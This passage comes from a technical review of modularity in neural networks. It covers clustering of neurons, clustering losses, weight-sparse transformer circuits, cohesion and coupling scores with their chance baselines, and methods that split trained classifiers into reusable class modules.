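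*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a later workshop paper by largely the same team, describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The 2021 results support that description for a minority of clusters and for input features, but not for classes.

### What neurons respond to and what they influence

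Two neurons can be similar because the same images activate them or because they affect the output in the same way. Lange and colleagues call these upstream and downstream similarity. They asked whether grouping neurons by each kind of similarity gives the same clusters. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy.

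Their simplest upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations across images. Another compares how sensitive the two neurons are to each pixel. On the downstream side, one measure compares the neurons' effects on the logits:

similarity of i and j = | average over images of Σ_c (∂y_c/∂h_i) · (∂y_c/∂h_j) |

where h_i is the activation of neuron i and y_c is the logit of class c. The other downstream measure uses the second derivative of the loss, which captures how far the effect of one neuron depends on the activation of the other. With and without normalisation, this makes eight measures.

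Suppose two neurons both respond to fur, but one raises the cat logit by 1 and the other lowers the ship logit by 1. Their activations rise and fall together, so they are similar upstream, but their downstream similarity is 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0. Now suppose one neuron responds to cats' faces and another to cats seen from behind, and both raise the cat logit by 1. Their downstream similarity is 1, even though they rarely respond to the same image.

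For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the division of a layer with the highest Newman–Girvan modularity. The upstream measures produced largely similar groupings of neurons, as did the downstream measures, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. Training made them only slightly more similar. Much of the similarity among the downstream groupings was already present in 500 untrained networks, while the similarity among the upstream groupings appeared only with training.

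A "cat module" could therefore mean the neurons that respond to cats or the neurons that affect the cat logit, which may be different sets. The networks were small and the task was simple, so the size of the disagreement may differ in larger classifiers.

The same experiments help explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable. Dropout raised modularity more than any other kind of regularisation, particularly by the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity by spreading functions across many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed. Lange and colleagues concluded that neurons within each cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another when dropout switches it off. They point out that this redundancy has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module.

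Weight decay, the L2 penalty on large weights, also raised modularity, though by less. The researchers had expected no effect, because the penalty does not favour any particular set of axes, whereas modules depend on individual neurons. They had expected an L1 penalty to separate the clusters, but its effect was weak.

### Modules built in advance

The clusters an algorithm finds in a trained network may not be the right ones. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by building the two modules of their toy network themselves. Each module has 25 fully interconnected neurons, so up to 625 connections can lead from one module to the other. Both modules are recurrent, meaning they update their activations over several time steps.

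Each module receives one digit. The network must output one module's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other module's digit otherwise.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from one module, they silenced a module and measured how well a readout could still identify each digit, and they checked how similar a module's activations stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. They rescaled each result so that 0 means no relation to a digit and 1 a perfect one. If M(m, k) is the result for module m and digit k, then

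F_m = M(m, 1) − M(m, 2)
specialisation of the network = |F₁ − F₂| / 2

The score is 1 when each module carries information about only its own digit, and 0 when both carry the same mixture.

All three measures showed weak specialisation until Q came close to its maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.4, about 69 connections between the modules remain in each direction, while a single connection in each direction gives Q = 0.498. Dozens of connections are evidently enough to give each module information about the other's digit beyond whether it is odd or even, which is all the task requires.

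Specialisation was lower when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then helps to identify the other. It was also much lower when both modules saw both digits. Module size then mattered most, and the modules specialised when each was too small to recognise both digits on its own. An ordinary image classifier resembles this shared-input design, because neurons for every class receive the same image, and it usually has more neurons than it needs. By analogy, training should do little to assign classes to separate neurons, though results from a toy network cannot establish this.

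In densely connected networks, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a module could be specialised at one step and not at the next.

Built-in divisions can have a stronger effect in larger vision networks. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes networks whose layers split into parallel branches, where related functions tend to gather in the same branch. It also presents evidence of similar groupings in networks without branches. These groupings consist of related visual functions and need not correspond to classes.

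### Training clusters apart

If ordinary training leaves clusters entangled, an added loss might separate them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried this without telling the network which neurons should serve which class. They divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into k clusters and measure

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

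With k random clusters of equal size, C is about 1/k, and C = 1 means that no connections cross between clusters. The training loss is the usual classification loss minus λC, so training favors moving weight inside the clusters.

Before this training, C was low. A network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters scored about 0.6, against 0.5 for random clusters. The small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60 with two clusters but only 0.24 with four, slightly below the random value of 0.25. The published algorithm clusters a layer's inputs and outputs separately and lists no step for matching the two sets of clusters. A mismatch could produce scores at or below chance, so these results are only weak evidence that the networks have no clusters.

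The loss made networks highly clusterable. After two passes of fine-tuning, Pythia-70m had a clusterability score of 0.98 with two clusters, 0.97 with four and 0.95 with eight. Golechha and colleagues mostly used four clusters, and they grouped neighbouring neurons arbitrarily because starting from clusters found by their algorithm brought no lasting benefit. A one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 became completely clusterable and still solved the task. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled that of an ordinary network, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm.

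Specialisation was tested by switching off all clusters except one, then by switching off only one. In the CIFAR-10 network trained with the loss, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters in the network trained without the loss also specialised in particular classes, so the loss had not made them more class-specific. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the loss, and the version with the loss performed worse.

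The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret because the paper describes the same counts in two conflicting ways. In the version trained with the loss, only one or two clusters can solve a typical example alone according to the main text, but three can according to an appendix.

The abstract of the first version, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), reports different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. The current version keeps only the claim that they are smaller. A circuit is what remains for one class after an automated procedure repeatedly removes connections that do not contribute. On average, circuits in the CIFAR-10 network trained without the loss had 61.25% more parameters than those in the network trained with it, so the latter were roughly 38% smaller.

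The loss could have achieved only a small part of this reduction by deleting connections between clusters. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 of these connections among 271,424 parameters, or under 0.4%. Four equal clusters in a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs would have 3,072 connections between them, but that is still only about 1.1%. The rest of the reduction must have come from elsewhere in the network, or from how the pruning procedure behaved on it.

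### Small circuits from sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, obtained a much larger reduction without defining any clusters. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the circuit that performs each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still performed the task to a set standard. They replaced the activation of each node outside the mask with that node's average. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An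 edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference follows from the definition of an edge. Between ten neurons and ten entries of the residual stream, a dense model has 100 edges, while a sparse model may have only a few. Even so, keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the task, and removing them severely damaged it.

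The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues found that another circuit, which tracks nested brackets, averages a bracket signal over the preceding text. They predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors, and this happened in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

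Other work extends these results but also casts doubt on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike weights in dense models. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. The method also requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

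### Why small circuits need not be separate

The size of a circuit measures how many parts the network needs for one class or task. Clusters are specialised if different classes need different parts, so circuits can shrink while clusters remain unspecialised.

In a hypothetical layer, 100 neurons are grouped into four clusters of 25 and serve ten classes. Before training with a clustering loss, each class needs a circuit of 60 neurons. Afterwards it needs only 20, five from each cluster. The circuits are smaller, but removing any cluster still removes a quarter of every class's circuit. The classes also still share neurons, because ten separate circuits of 20 would require 200 neurons and the layer has only 100.

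A clustering loss encourages each neuron to depend on fewer inputs, without any reference to classes. In a layer with 64 inputs and four equal, separate clusters, each output neuron depends on 16 inputs instead of 64, so there are fewer connections to trace back from it, whatever class it serves. Golechha and colleagues also argue that a clustered layer can represent far fewer features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so four groups of 16 neurons have far fewer of them than one group of 64. But this argument assumes that each feature stays within one cluster, and a later layer without clusters can still combine signals from all four.

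Sparse weights likewise reduce the number of connections without reserving the remaining ones for one task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

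## How class modules are scored

Once each class has its own module, researchers can count how many neurons two classes share. They usually report four scores: accuracy, the fraction of neurons a module keeps, cohesion and coupling. Cohesion and coupling come from software engineering, where they describe how well a program is divided into parts.

### From programs to networks

The software designer Larry Constantine developed the ideas of coupling and cohesiveness in the mid-1960s and first published them in 1968, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography *Larry L. Constantine*. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defines coupling as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. Strong coupling makes a module harder to understand or change on its own. Cohesiveness is how closely the elements within one module belong together.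 It has six grades, from coincidental, where the elements have no meaningful relation, to functional, where they all help perform a single function.

Some of their warnings also apply to networks. They thought a simple index of coupling would be hard to find, because coupling depends on how complicated a connection is and what passes through it. They also observed that splitting up an existing program, which is similar to cutting modules out of a trained network, can produce modules with the lowest grade of cohesiveness.

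*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) first defined cohesion and coupling for neural networks. It defined cohesion as the average overlap between the parts of the network used for different images of the same class, and coupling as the overlap between the modules of different classes.

These definitions narrow the original ideas. Shared neurons resemble storage shared by several program modules, which Stevens and colleagues treated as only one form of coupling. A connection from a neuron found only in the cat module to a neuron found only in the dog module does not affect the network score. Two modules can therefore have a coupling of 0 and still be densely connected, which would give them a high n-cut. High cohesion means that images of a class use the same neurons, but those neurons need not work together on one function. Qi and colleagues themselves call the evaluation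 of cohesion and coupling an open problem.

### The formulas

Let Uᵢ be the set of neurons that image i uses, M_c the module for class c, and N the number of neurons in the network. Then

cohesion of c = average of |Uᵢ ∩ Uⱼ| / |Uᵢ ∪ Uⱼ| over all pairs of images i, j in class c

coupling of c and d = |M_c ∩ M_d| / |M_c ∪ M_d|

retention rate = average of |M_c| / N over all classes

The fraction in the first two formulas is the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that are in at least one of them. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. A network's cohesion is the average over its classes, and its coupling is the average over all pairs of classes. Qi and colleagues count convolution kernels and report a kernel retention rate. Bi and colleagues apply the same formulas to single neurons in vision transformers.

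The cohesion and coupling scores depend on how we decide which neurons an image uses. Qi and colleagues attach a small extra layer called a mask generator to each convolutional layer and train it along with the network. The mask generator computes a number from 0 to 1 for each kernel and multiplies the kernel's output by it. An image uses a kernel if the number is above zero. In ordinary networks, which have no mask generators, they count a kernel as used if any entry of its output is nonzero. An ordinary CNN uses most of its kernels for every image by that rule, so its cohesion and coupling are both high. The rule would be of little use for a vision transformer, because the outputs of its linear layers are almost never exactly zero.

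A class's module keeps the neurons that enough images of that class use. In the simplest version, one image is enough, so the module contains every neuron that any image of the class uses. In their main experiments, Qi and colleagues keep a kernel only if more than 90% of the class's training images use it.

Accuracy can refer to several tests:

- **The whole modular model.** The network classifies test images into all its classes with the mask generators still attached.
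- **One module against the rest.** The cat module answers yes or no to the question of whether an image shows a cat.
- **Recombined modules.** The modules for a few classes together solve a smaller task, such as telling cats from dogs.

The whole-model test is weak evidence of how extracted modules perform, because it gives each image its own mask, whereas an extracted module applies one fixed mask to every image. An average over test images can also hide disagreements between a module and the original network near the decision boundary.

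*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) describes a method that recombines modules by running them side by side, taking only the cat score from the cat module and only the dog score from the dog module, and picking the higher one. Qi and colleagues instead merge the masks into one smaller network, add a new output layer with random weights, and fine-tune the result for a few passes over the training images.

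### An example with ten neurons

Suppose a network has ten neurons and classifies images into two classes, A and B, with two images in each. The class A images use neurons {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5}. The class B images use {4, 6, 7} and {4, 6, 8}. The A images share three of the five neurons that either one uses, so the cohesion of A is 0.6. The B images share two of four, so the cohesion of B is 0.5. The other scores depend on how many of a class's images must use a neuron for the neuron to count as part of the module.

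| | Neurons used by any image | Neurons used by more than 90% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Module B | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 6 |
| Retention | 50% and 40% | 30% and 20% |
| Coupling | 1/8 | 0 |

The network is the same in both columns. Neuron 4 drops out of module A because the network uses it for only one of the two A images. Module A may no longer recognise that image, but only an accuracy test could show this.

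The stricter rule can also raise cohesion. If each image's set also leaves out the neurons that the module dropped, both A images have the set {1, 2, 3}, both B images have the set {4, 6}, and both classes have a cohesion of 1. Qi and colleagues appear to filter the sets this way, since their cohesion scores change with the threshold. For one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the retention rate from 37.4% to 24.7%, raised cohesion from 0.857 to 0.944 and lowered coupling from 0.359 to 0.241.

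### Different measurements under the same name

*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) uses the Jaccard index to compare each module with the whole model, so its scores don't measure the overlap between classes. Because the module is part of the model, their intersection is the module and their union is the model, and the index is the fraction of the model that the module keeps. The value of 0.75 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 means that modules keep about three quarters of the network.

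*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) measures the overlap between two modules as the number of weights they share divided by the number of weights in the original network. This makes small modules look almost separate. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the average module contains 2.7% of the network's weights and the average overlap is 1.4%. Two typical modules therefore share about half of their weights, and their Jaccard index is 1.4 / (2.7 + 2.7 − 1.4) = 0.35.

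A module's reported size also depends on whether researchers count neurons, kernels or weights. If a module keeps 20% of the neurons in two neighbouring layers, it keeps 4% of the weights between them. Qi and colleagues report that their modules from a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 keep 17% of the kernels. Ngo and colleagues applied the same method to a VGG-16 on the same dataset and found that the modules kept 52% of the weights. The figures probably differ because the method copies the fully connected layers whole into every module, and the kernel count omits those layers.

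High overlap between modules can also be the goal. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) treats a higher Jaccard index as an advantage because modules that share more connections form a smaller network when recombined.

### Overlap by chance

Large modules overlap even if someone picks their neurons at random. Suppose two random masks each keep a share p of the neurons. A given neuron is in both masks with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². In a large network the expected overlap is therefore

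chance overlap = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share kept by each mask (p) | Chance overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |

For masks that keep different shares p and q, the formula becomes pq / (p + q − pq). *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves this for independently chosen sets.

A coupling of 0.3 is slightly below chance if each module keeps half the neurons, but almost six times chance if each keeps a tenth. In the ResNet-18 example, raising the threshold lowered coupling by 0.118. Chance overlap fell from 0.23 to 0.14 over the same range, so the smaller modules could account for about three quarters of the drop. In the ten-neuron example, a coupling of 0 is no evidence of separation, because two random masks with three and two neurons share no neurons 47% of the time.

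High overlap can be just as uninformative, because random selections may overlap almost as much. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that repeated extractions from the same trained transformer had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80, while random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77 when the network was 75% sparse.

Dividing the overlap by chance overlap can give a high score even when two circuits share few edges, because chance overlap can be tiny. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, extracted thousands of circuits for one task from GPT-2 small, using different but defensible settings. The average Jaccard index was 0.14, about 45 times the chance overlap for a circuit of median size, but the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

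The formula p / (2 − p) also assumes that modules keep the same share of every layer. Suppose a network has two layers of 100 neurons, and each module keeps 90 neurons from the first and 10 from the second. Each module keeps half the network, so the formula gives 0.33. But two modules with neurons picked at random within each layer would share about 81 neurons in the first layer and 1 in the second, out of about 99 and 19 that at least one of them keeps. The chance overlap is then 82/118, or 0.69.

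Real modules can differ greatly from layer to layer. In the VGG-16 that Ngo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15% in the last three. A fair baseline therefore uses random masks that keep the same number of neurons as the real modules in every layer. Coupling below that baseline means that modules share fewer neurons than they would by chance, while coupling above it means that they share more, perhaps because some neurons detect edges or textures that are useful for recognising every class.

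The extraction method itself adds noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits extracted from inputs in the same frequency band with circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band overlapped more in all five models, but the difference was about as large as the variation between two runs of the method on the same data. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from language models with two methods. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

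### How good scores can mislead

A mask generator that ignores the image and always produces the same mask has a perfect cohesion score of 1. Its coupling score is also 1, so readers can detect the failure when they see both scores.

Suppose someone assigns a random tenth of the neurons to each class and uses that mask for every image of the class. Cohesion is again 1, retention is 10% and coupling is about 0.05. All three scores look excellent, although the masks are unrelated to how the network recognises images. Applying the masks to a network trained without them and measuring its accuracy would probably reveal this. But a network trained with the masks may learn to use the neurons assigned to each class, much as the networks that Filan and colleagues trained kept part of a randomly assigned grouping.

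The simplest way to raise a module's accuracy is to keep every kernel, as *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* points out. Its search method therefore also rewards differences between modules, typically with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on the average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index).

One-against-rest accuracy can be high even for a module that never detects its class. With ten equally common classes, a cat module that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time, and with a hundred classes, 99%. In the ten-class case, a module that recognises half of all cats and never labels anything else a cat scores 95%.

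Testing a module only on images of its own class can overstate how well it works, because a module that always answers with that class would score 100%. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* describes how a masked network can give its own class the highest score whatever the image shows. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* describes the same problem in modules built from images of one class, and a remedy that restores some of the removed parts by also using images of other classes. A better score averages a module's accuracy on its own class and its accuracy on all other classes, so that a module that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

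Recombined modules need to be compared with an ordinary network on the same smaller task, because telling two classes apart is easier than telling ten apart. The ordinary VGG-16 that Qi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92.3% accuracy on all ten classes but 99.4% on pairs of classes.

Fine-tuning can also make a poor module score well. Qi and colleagues report that recombined VGG-16 modules reached 99.2% on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes after fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues, who propose a competing method, tested the same approach without fine-tuning, on tasks with two to ten classes. Average accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it was 6.8%, compared with 78.2%. The test is harsh because Qi and colleagues designed their method to include fine-tuning, but it shows that the extracted modules did not work well without it.

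The mask generators may be part of the reason. They are trained to produce similar masks within a class and different masks between classes, so the masks carry information about the class. Later layers could learn to use the pattern of active kernels to identify the class. An extracted module applies the same mask to every image, which removes that information.

### Controls

A module's score is easier to interpret when researchers also compute it for a module that should score poorly. The simplest comparison is a random module with the same number of neurons in each layer. It needs the same treatment as the real module, including any new output layer and fine-tuning. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports this kind of test on a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. The researchers kept a circuit of six of the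 network's 16 attention heads and measured the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The circuit reached 0.953, while 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit.

Circuits must be the same size for a fair comparison. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about the model, such as which layers contribute most, and measured how often the statements for two circuits differed. Across all sizes, the statements differed more often for extracted circuits than for random ones (73% against 68%). Among circuits of the same size, they differed less often for extracted circuits (27% against 42%). Li and Subramani match the types of component as well as size, because removing a whole MLP block is not comparable to removing one attention head.

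Scoring an untrained network shows how much of a module's score comes from the images and the procedure rather than from training. Images of the same class often look alike, so they may activate similar neurons even if the weights are random. Fine-tuning might also teach a randomly initialised module to recognise its class. For these reasons, Béna and Goodman compared their masks with masks for untrained networks. Li and Subramani provide related evidence from a language model, OLMo-2-1B. At many points during training, they measured reuse, the share of each example's circuit that also appears in the circuits of at least half the examples. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of training, so a network can consistently use the same parts for a task it cannot yet do.

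The remaining control is to test a module on the wrong class. If the dog module, after the same fine-tuning, recognises cats as well as the cat module does, neither is specific to its class. Removal allows a similar test:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed) − (average accuracy lost on that task when another task's circuit is removed)

Li and Subramani measured this gap for six tasks in five language models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with the other. With the first method, median reuse was 88.6%, so the circuits were highly consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but their median reuse was 3.9%.

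## Cutting class modules out of networks after training

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split trained classifiers into one working module per class, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They wanted developers to be able to combine modules from different networks without training anything, for example to build a classifier for 0–9, A and B from a digit network and a letter network. Later methods produce much smaller modules but follow the same plan of finding the parts of the network a class uses, removing the rest, and turning what remains into a yes-or-no classifier for that class.

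### Splitting a network by its activations

Pan and Rajan started with 16 small, fully connected networks, each with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons. They trained them on four sets of small images with ten classes each: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, the letters A to J, and handwritten Japanese characters. To build a module for the digit 0, for example, the method works as follows:

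1. Feed 1,000 training images of zeros through the network. Whenever a hidden neuron's value before ReLU is zero or less, set its incoming weights and its bias to zero. A weight that one image removes stays removed, so the method keeps only what all the images so far have used. It stops removing weights when less than a tenth of those leading into the output layer remain.
2. Feed in some images of the other nine digits, and restore the incoming weights of the hidden neurons that are active on them.
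3. Merge the nine outputs for the other digits into a single "not 0" output, whose weights are the averages of theirs.

Without the second step, the module would classify every image as "0", because the first step removes what the network uses to recognise other classes. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting an "if" from a program and keeping one branch, which then runs for every input.

It is hard to decide how much to restore, and Pan and Rajan tried four versions. One of them restored weights first and removed them afterwards. In 14 of the 16 networks, this gave modules that were almost separate, with an average Jaccard index of 0.04. But when Pan and Rajan recombined the ten modules of each of these networks, average accuracy was 13%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was high only in the other two networks, at 96% and 84%, where the modules overlapped much more, with Jaccard indices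 of 0.45 and 0.54.

The most accurate version restored the weights into a class's output only if the network gave that class a probability above 50%. To recombine the modules, Pan and Rajan ran all ten on each image. If exactly one module classified the image as its own class, they chose that class. Otherwise, they chose the class whose module gave it the highest probability. On average, the recombined modules were 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the intact networks. Without one network that gained 3.45 points, the average loss would still be only 0.24 points.

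The modules overlapped heavily, with Jaccard indices from 0.40 to 0.75. In the nine networks whose modules matched or beat the original, an average of 34% of the connections were zero, so a module kept about two thirds of them. These modules had an average index of 0.56, compared with about 0.49 for two random masks of that size. They therefore overlapped slightly more than random masks would if the index counts as shared only the connections that both modules keep, which Pan and Rajan do not specify.

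### Reusing and replacing modules

Two modules from the same network could tell their classes apart about as well as a new network trained on just those two classes. Modules from different networks were less accurate when combined. Pan and Rajan found that accuracy was 5.4 percentage points below that of a newly trained network when they paired digits with letters, and 8.3 points below when they paired digits with Japanese characters. The twelve-symbol classifier built from modules reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for a network trained on all twelve symbols.

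Accuracy was lowest when the two modules came from the same position in their class lists, such as 0 and A (both first) or 1 and B (both second). These pairs averaged 74% for digits with letters and 77% for digits with Japanese characters, far below the other pairs. The pair 3 and D reached 54.8%, compared with 99.5% for a newly trained network. List order is unrelated to what the symbols look like, so some of the loss probably comes from how the procedure handles the outputs rather than from what the modules can recognise.

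Pan and Rajan also repaired a faulty network. They trained it on 500 images of the digit 5 and 6,000 of each other digit, then replaced its module for 5 with one from a network trained on more 5s. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.7%.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

This method doesn't carry over directly to CNNs, because a kernel applies the same weights at every position. Deleting a weight to turn off one position would turn off the others too. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan left the kernels intact and listed which positions in each channel's map to set to zero. They therefore count individual positions in each channel as "neurons", rather than whole channels.

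The convolutional method also drops a neuron only if it is inactive on all images of the class, whereas the 2020 method drops a neuron's weights if the neuron is inactive on even one. Like the 2020 method, it then uses images of other classes to restore some neurons.

Pan and Rajan tested three ResNets, with 20, 32 and 56 layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class selection from ImageNet. On average, the modules kept 63% of the neurons and, when recombined, were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the intact network. Smaller modules sometimes did much worse. On the ImageNet selection, the intact ResNet-32 reached 31.8% accuracy. Modules that kept 72% of its neurons reached 31.5%, while a version of the method that kept 33% reached 21.0%. The difference was slight in ResNet-56, where modules with 71% of the neurons reached 31.0% and modules with 30% reached 30.0%.

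Combined modules from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scored 12.1 points lower than a newly trained network. The modules had never been exposed to each other's classes, so Pan and Rajan repeated the second step with images of the other module's class, which reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested published ResNet-20 modules, apparently made with this method, in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*. The modules had lost only 14% of their neurons on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on each module's yes-or-no question fell from 92.9% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-100 modules performed poorly, with accuracy falling from 72.9% to 59.5%.

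Many recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, use activation functions that almost never output exactly zero, so it is unclear which neurons count as "inactive". Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, instead compared each neuron's typical activation on examples of a class with its typical activation on other examples. Across 60 networks for text tasks, recombined modules lost an average of 0.6 points of accuracy. For networks that produce several outputs in sequence, the method had to treat each time step separately.

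### Learning a mask for each class

Activations show which neurons respond to a class, but not which ones the network's answer depends on. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* instead trains a mask for each class on whether an input belongs to that class. As in Béna and Goodman's work on masks, the network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts a score for each weight. The mask keeps the top-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of weights in each layer. A small extra layer, also trained, converts the network's ten logits into a single yes-or-no answer.

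The study used fully connected networks of the same sizes as Pan and Rajan's. With 10% of the weights in each module, the ten recombined modules reached 95.9% to 96.8% accuracy on MNIST and 84.6% to 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Pan and Rajan's much larger modules had reached similar accuracy.

The study also tested every MNIST module on every digit. Half the images in each test showed the digit being tested, and half showed other digits. Modules scored between 91% and 99.6% on their own digit and between 43% and 47% on the others. The paper concludes that each module can classify only its own class.

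A perfect module would get the same low scores. Suppose the module for 0 is tested on the digit 1. Half the test images are ones, and the module outputs "no" for all of them, which this test counts as wrong. About one in nine of the other images is a zero, and the module outputs "yes" for those, which also counts as wrong. It is right about the remaining eight ninths of that half, so its score is ½ × 8/9 = 44.4%. The table therefore confirms that each module detects its own digit and rejects the others, but it cannot show that the module's weights are specific to that digit, since the whole network with the same extra layer would produce much the same table.

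The study adds a loss that pulls the masks towards one another so that modules share more weights. In a network with one hidden layer, where each module used 10% of the weights, two modules together used 17.5% of the weights without this loss and 12.2% with it. The corresponding Jaccard indices are about 0.14 and 0.64, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The same trained network can therefore yield modules that are mostly separate or mostly shared, depending on whether the search includes this loss. Milder versions of the loss left the modules' accuracy at about 99%.

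### Searching for kernels

*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* presents two methods that remove whole kernels, which makes the extracted network smaller and faster. Earlier methods set parts to zero but left the module as large as the original network.

The first method, CNNSplitter, uses a genetic algorithm. A network with 4,224 kernels has 2⁴²²⁴ possible modules for each class, far too many to search. CNNSplitter therefore ranks the kernels in each layer by how strongly they respond to the class, divides them into 10 or 100 groups, and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It starts with 100 candidate modules per class and picks the best 50 as parents. It then swaps sections between pairs of parents and flips each keep-or-drop choice with probability 0.1. It repeats this for up to 200 generations, scoring candidates mainly on their accuracy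 when recombined with modules for the other classes.

The second method, GradSplitter, uses gradient descent to choose which kernels each module keeps. Each module's mask has a number for every kernel, and the module keeps the kernel if that number is positive. This threshold gives no useful gradient, so the method computes gradients as if changes in the number passed through it unchanged. Each module also gets two small layers that turn the ten logits into one probability. The loss is the classification error of the ten modules together, plus 0.1 times the share of kernels kept.

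The table shows results for a plain CNN and a residual CNN, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Network | Intact accuracy | CNNSplitter accuracy | CNNSplitter kernels kept | GradSplitter accuracy | GradSplitter kernels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 86.1% | 62% | 88.9% | 41% |
| Plain, SVHN | 95.4% | 93.9% | 53% | 95.7% | 35% |
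| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 85.6% | 58% | 89.1% | 41% |
| Residual, SVHN | 95.1% | 93.5% | 54% | 94.7% | 30% |

GradSplitter was better on both counts. It kept more kernels than CNNSplitter in the early layers and fewer in the later ones, which fits the common finding that early layers detect general features and later layers detect class-specific ones. In a larger test with 60 networks, its modules kept 44% of the kernels and lost 0.4 points.

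The size of a module depends partly on the settings, so it doesn't measure how much of the network a class needs. In the plain CIFAR-10 network, lowering the weight on module size from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of kernels kept in the module from 41% to 54%, while accuracy changed by 0.3 points.

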